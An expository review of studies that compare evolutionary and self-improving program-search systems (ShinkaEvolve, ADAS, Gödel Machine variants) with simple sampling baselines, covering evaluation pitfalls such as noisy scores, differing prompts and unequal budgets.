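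Dodge and colleagues trained two kinds of program to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did better with fewer than about ten trials, and a neural network did better with more. But each trial took 39 seconds for the neural network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression, so the ranking would switch at a different point if both methods had equal time instead of an equal number of trials.

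*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in evolutionary search. On a geometry problem, the program AdaEvolve had the best expected score for one run, but EvoX had the best score after 40 runs. EvoX's lead was under 1% and depended on the single best run of each program, so the reversal could be luck.

Readers can rarely check for such reversals. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials it took to find them.

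### Random sampling against ShinkaEvolve

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared elaborate evolutionary systems with two very simple methods. The first, random sampling, asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second, a sequential variant, asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran, and includes them and their scores in the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts again. It doesn't favour high-scoring programs until it picks the final winner.

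They compared mainly against ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve. They also used AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle's machine-learning competitions.

| Tasks | Budget for each method | Opponent | Random sampling matched or beat it | Sequential variant matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
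| Kaggle competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Optimization problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

On the mathematical problems, two of the successes in each count are ties. The sequential variant therefore beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and lost on three, a margin far too small to show that the sequential variant is better. ShinkaEvolve also had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. The result supports the weaker claim that ShinkaEvolve's extra components made no large, consistent difference at a $20 budget.

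A weak setup of ShinkaEvolve could explain this, but that is not very likely. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted its settings after finding that the defaults did badly, and Robert Lange, who led its development, helped with the runs. Random sampling did clearly worse than AIDE on the Kaggle competitions, so the simplest method isn't always enough. Both simple methods needed a debugging step added there, because programs written in one go almost never ran.

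#### Prompts and search spaces

One of the nine problems is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt gives the best known sum and offers advice, such as putting larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, since the standard prompt would get three of the four successes 20% of the time even if the prompt made no difference. But the prompt could matter enough to decide a comparison, and papers often use different prompts for different methods.

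Giving every method the same prompt does not fully solve this. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to the two simple methods, both found worse packings than with the minimal prompt. The expert prompt may address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make and the simple methods don't. A fair test could use a minimal prompt for every method, as this study did, or spend equal effort on a prompt for each.

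The search space mattered even more on another problem, finding the lowest possible bound in an inequality. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a formula with a few coefficients, and all three methods in the study also reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow more coefficients and avoid some rounding errors, and all three methods reached 0.3482, again for $20. The researchers' rewrite lowered the bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had. If only one method had received the new version, it would have looked far better than the others.

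### Noisy scores in the search for agent designs

Gideoni and colleagues also tested systems that design scaffolds, which are programs that make several model calls and combine the results. The scaffolds used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to answer AIME mathematics questions. ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and an older system called ADAS each tested roughly 50 to 90 designs on the 30 questions from 2024, three times each. The researchers then tested each method's best-scoring design on the 2025 questions.

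The winning designs lost more than 10% in accuracy between the two years. Majority voting, a hand-written scaffold that asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, lost about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain why both lost accuracy, but the winning designs' extra loss is what we would expect from choosing the luckiest of many designs. Majority voting also beat all the searched designs on the 2025 questions.

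In these first tests, random sampling seemed the best of the three search methods. The researchers then evaluated the winning scaffolds ten times instead of three. The estimated probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from random sampling in a single test was 0.49, so the apparent difference had disappeared.

Evaluating every design ten times would take a lot of compute, so they recommend an evaluation cascade, which gives every design a small test and retests only the promising ones, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests. If a team has 50 designs, answering 300 questions with each takes 15,000 attempts. Answering 90 questions with each and then 300 more with the top ten takes 7,500. However, the cascade can discard a good design that was unlucky in the first stage.

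To pick the winner, they propose the probability of dominance, which is the chance that a design scores highest when one test score is drawn at random from each design, with ties shared. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the rest of the time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but the first wins 90% of the time. The measure therefore suits someone who needs a reliable scaffold, but someone who can run both repeatedly and check the answers would do better with the second.

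With both changes, the search became more reliable, but random sampling found a scaffold that did only about as well as majority voting with ten answers, a method that people had written by hand.

### Loops that design or rewrite agents

ADAS shows its model all earlier designs and their scores so that the model can learn from them. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether this helps. In one version, the model saw all earlier designs. In a second, it saw only the seven hand-written designs it started with, so each new design was an independent attempt. In a third, an evolutionary version, it saw the seven best designs so far.

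| Average over four sets of questions | Best design, training score | Same design, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written design | not given | 49.0 |
| Model sees all earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Model ignores earlier designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| Model sees the seven best | 60.3 | 55.2 |

Ignoring the earlier designs worked better than showing all of them, by 3.7 points. The size of that difference is uncertain, because each version had only three runs and nearly three-quarters of the difference came from one set of mathematics questions in several languages. Showing the seven best designs worked about as well as ignoring all of them. The loop improved on the hand-written designs, but this experiment gives no sign that building on earlier results was the reason.

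The new designs also cost more to use. El and colleagues calculated how many questions a designed agent would have to answer before its cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search, fell below a hand-written agent's. The number was about 15,000 for two of the four sets when the model ignored earlier designs. In every other case, the designed agent never became cheaper.

A loop in which an agent rewrites its own code is usually compared with another loop. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in which an agent rewrites itself after looking at one failed task. In the extended version, the agent can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's attempt at the same task. Both systems started with the same agent and model, and each had 200 evaluations and 24 rewrites.

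| Success rate | Original agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, transfer from Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro, transfer from Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The comparison between the two loops is well matched, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. But the study's main comparison doesn't include independent sampling, which would mean asking the model for 24 separate rewrites of the original agent and using the same 200 evaluations to choose among them. Without it, nobody can tell how much either loop gained by building on its own rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper compares the system with versions that lack one of its main parts, but those versions are still loops.

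The first two rows also give scores on tasks that the loops used during the search, so the other two rows are better evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, and one of their results suggests that luck affects the scores. Without the comparison with other agents, their system could still compare two of its own attempts, but it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Either comparing its own attempts lowers the score when used alone, or scores can differ by several points between runs.

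The comparison in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) is harder to interpret. Its system, SIFT, uses a language model to judge which rewrites look promising before testing them. SIFT scored 35.1% on Polyglot, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and used far less computation. Both used o3-mini to solve the tasks. But SIFT used a different model to write the changes, because the original was no longer available, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the judge. It scored 29.8% without a judge and 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the judge. Most of its higher score may therefore come from the stronger judge, although it still used less computation.

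### Whether sampling stops improving

Someone who builds loops can reply that small budgets favour sampling. Suppose a good program needs four separate improvements, and the model has an independent 1 in 10 chance of finding each one per attempt. A program written from scratch has all four only once in 10,000 attempts, but a loop that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about 40 attempts. Sampling soon stops improving on such a problem, while the loop continues. This argument assumes that the scoring program can detect each improvement, and it doesn't apply if one good idea solves the whole problem.

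The best evidence on this comes from Oved and colleagues' study of tokens, which drew 8,000 independent programs for each of five tasks and compared them with evolutionary search at equal cost. The last doubling of the sample size improved the best result by less than 1.5% on four tasks and by 3.6% on the fifth. Evolutionary search was still improving when the samples ran out, so its lead would probably have grown with more samples.

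At that point, evolutionary search led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of program and task. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it led by 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent advantage of evolutionary search comes from counting candidates instead of tokens. Their figures only partly support this, because switching from equal candidates to equal tokens reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%, even though sampling got about six times as many attempts. The extra samples used few tokens but added little, as the loop-builders would predict.

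Removing invalid programs made a much larger difference. On one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions, but the highest-scoring program scheduled only three. One evolutionary method scored about five times as high as sampling when such programs were included, and 2% higher when they were removed.

A lead of a few percent is also not always small. On circle packing, evolutionary search led by up to 4%, while AlphaEvolve's celebrated record beat the previous one by less than 0.1%. The lead depends on the model too. When Oved and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolutionary search led by 30% on average.

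A simple loop can beat sampling. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), the model repeatedly edits the best program found so far, which is the only one the system keeps. With the same number of model responses, this did better than repeatedly editing the original program on two mathematical problems and about equally well on a third. Each method had three runs per problem. The paper's record for circle packing came from a run with a longer time limit, so it isn't part of that comparison.

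Gupta and colleagues used nearly the same simple loop as their baseline. Across 12 combinations of model and problem, no harness was reliably better than the others, and versions of OpenEvolve, a popular evolutionary system, generally did worse than simpler ones. These two studies suggest that building on the best result so far often helps, but elaborate methods for deciding what to build on are much harder to justify.

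Gideoni and colleagues argue that their findings probably hold at larger budgets. They cite a result from Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose simpler proof-writing agent did about as well as a more elaborate one at budgets of hundreds of dollars. But the simpler agent also revised its proofs in response to errors, so this result doesn't show that independent sampling does as well.

A team that believes its loop needs a large budget can test this by plotting each method's best score against the money spent, up to the budget at which it expects the loop to win. If the team can't afford to spend that much, it can report that the loop was still improving when the money ran out, but not that the loop would have won.
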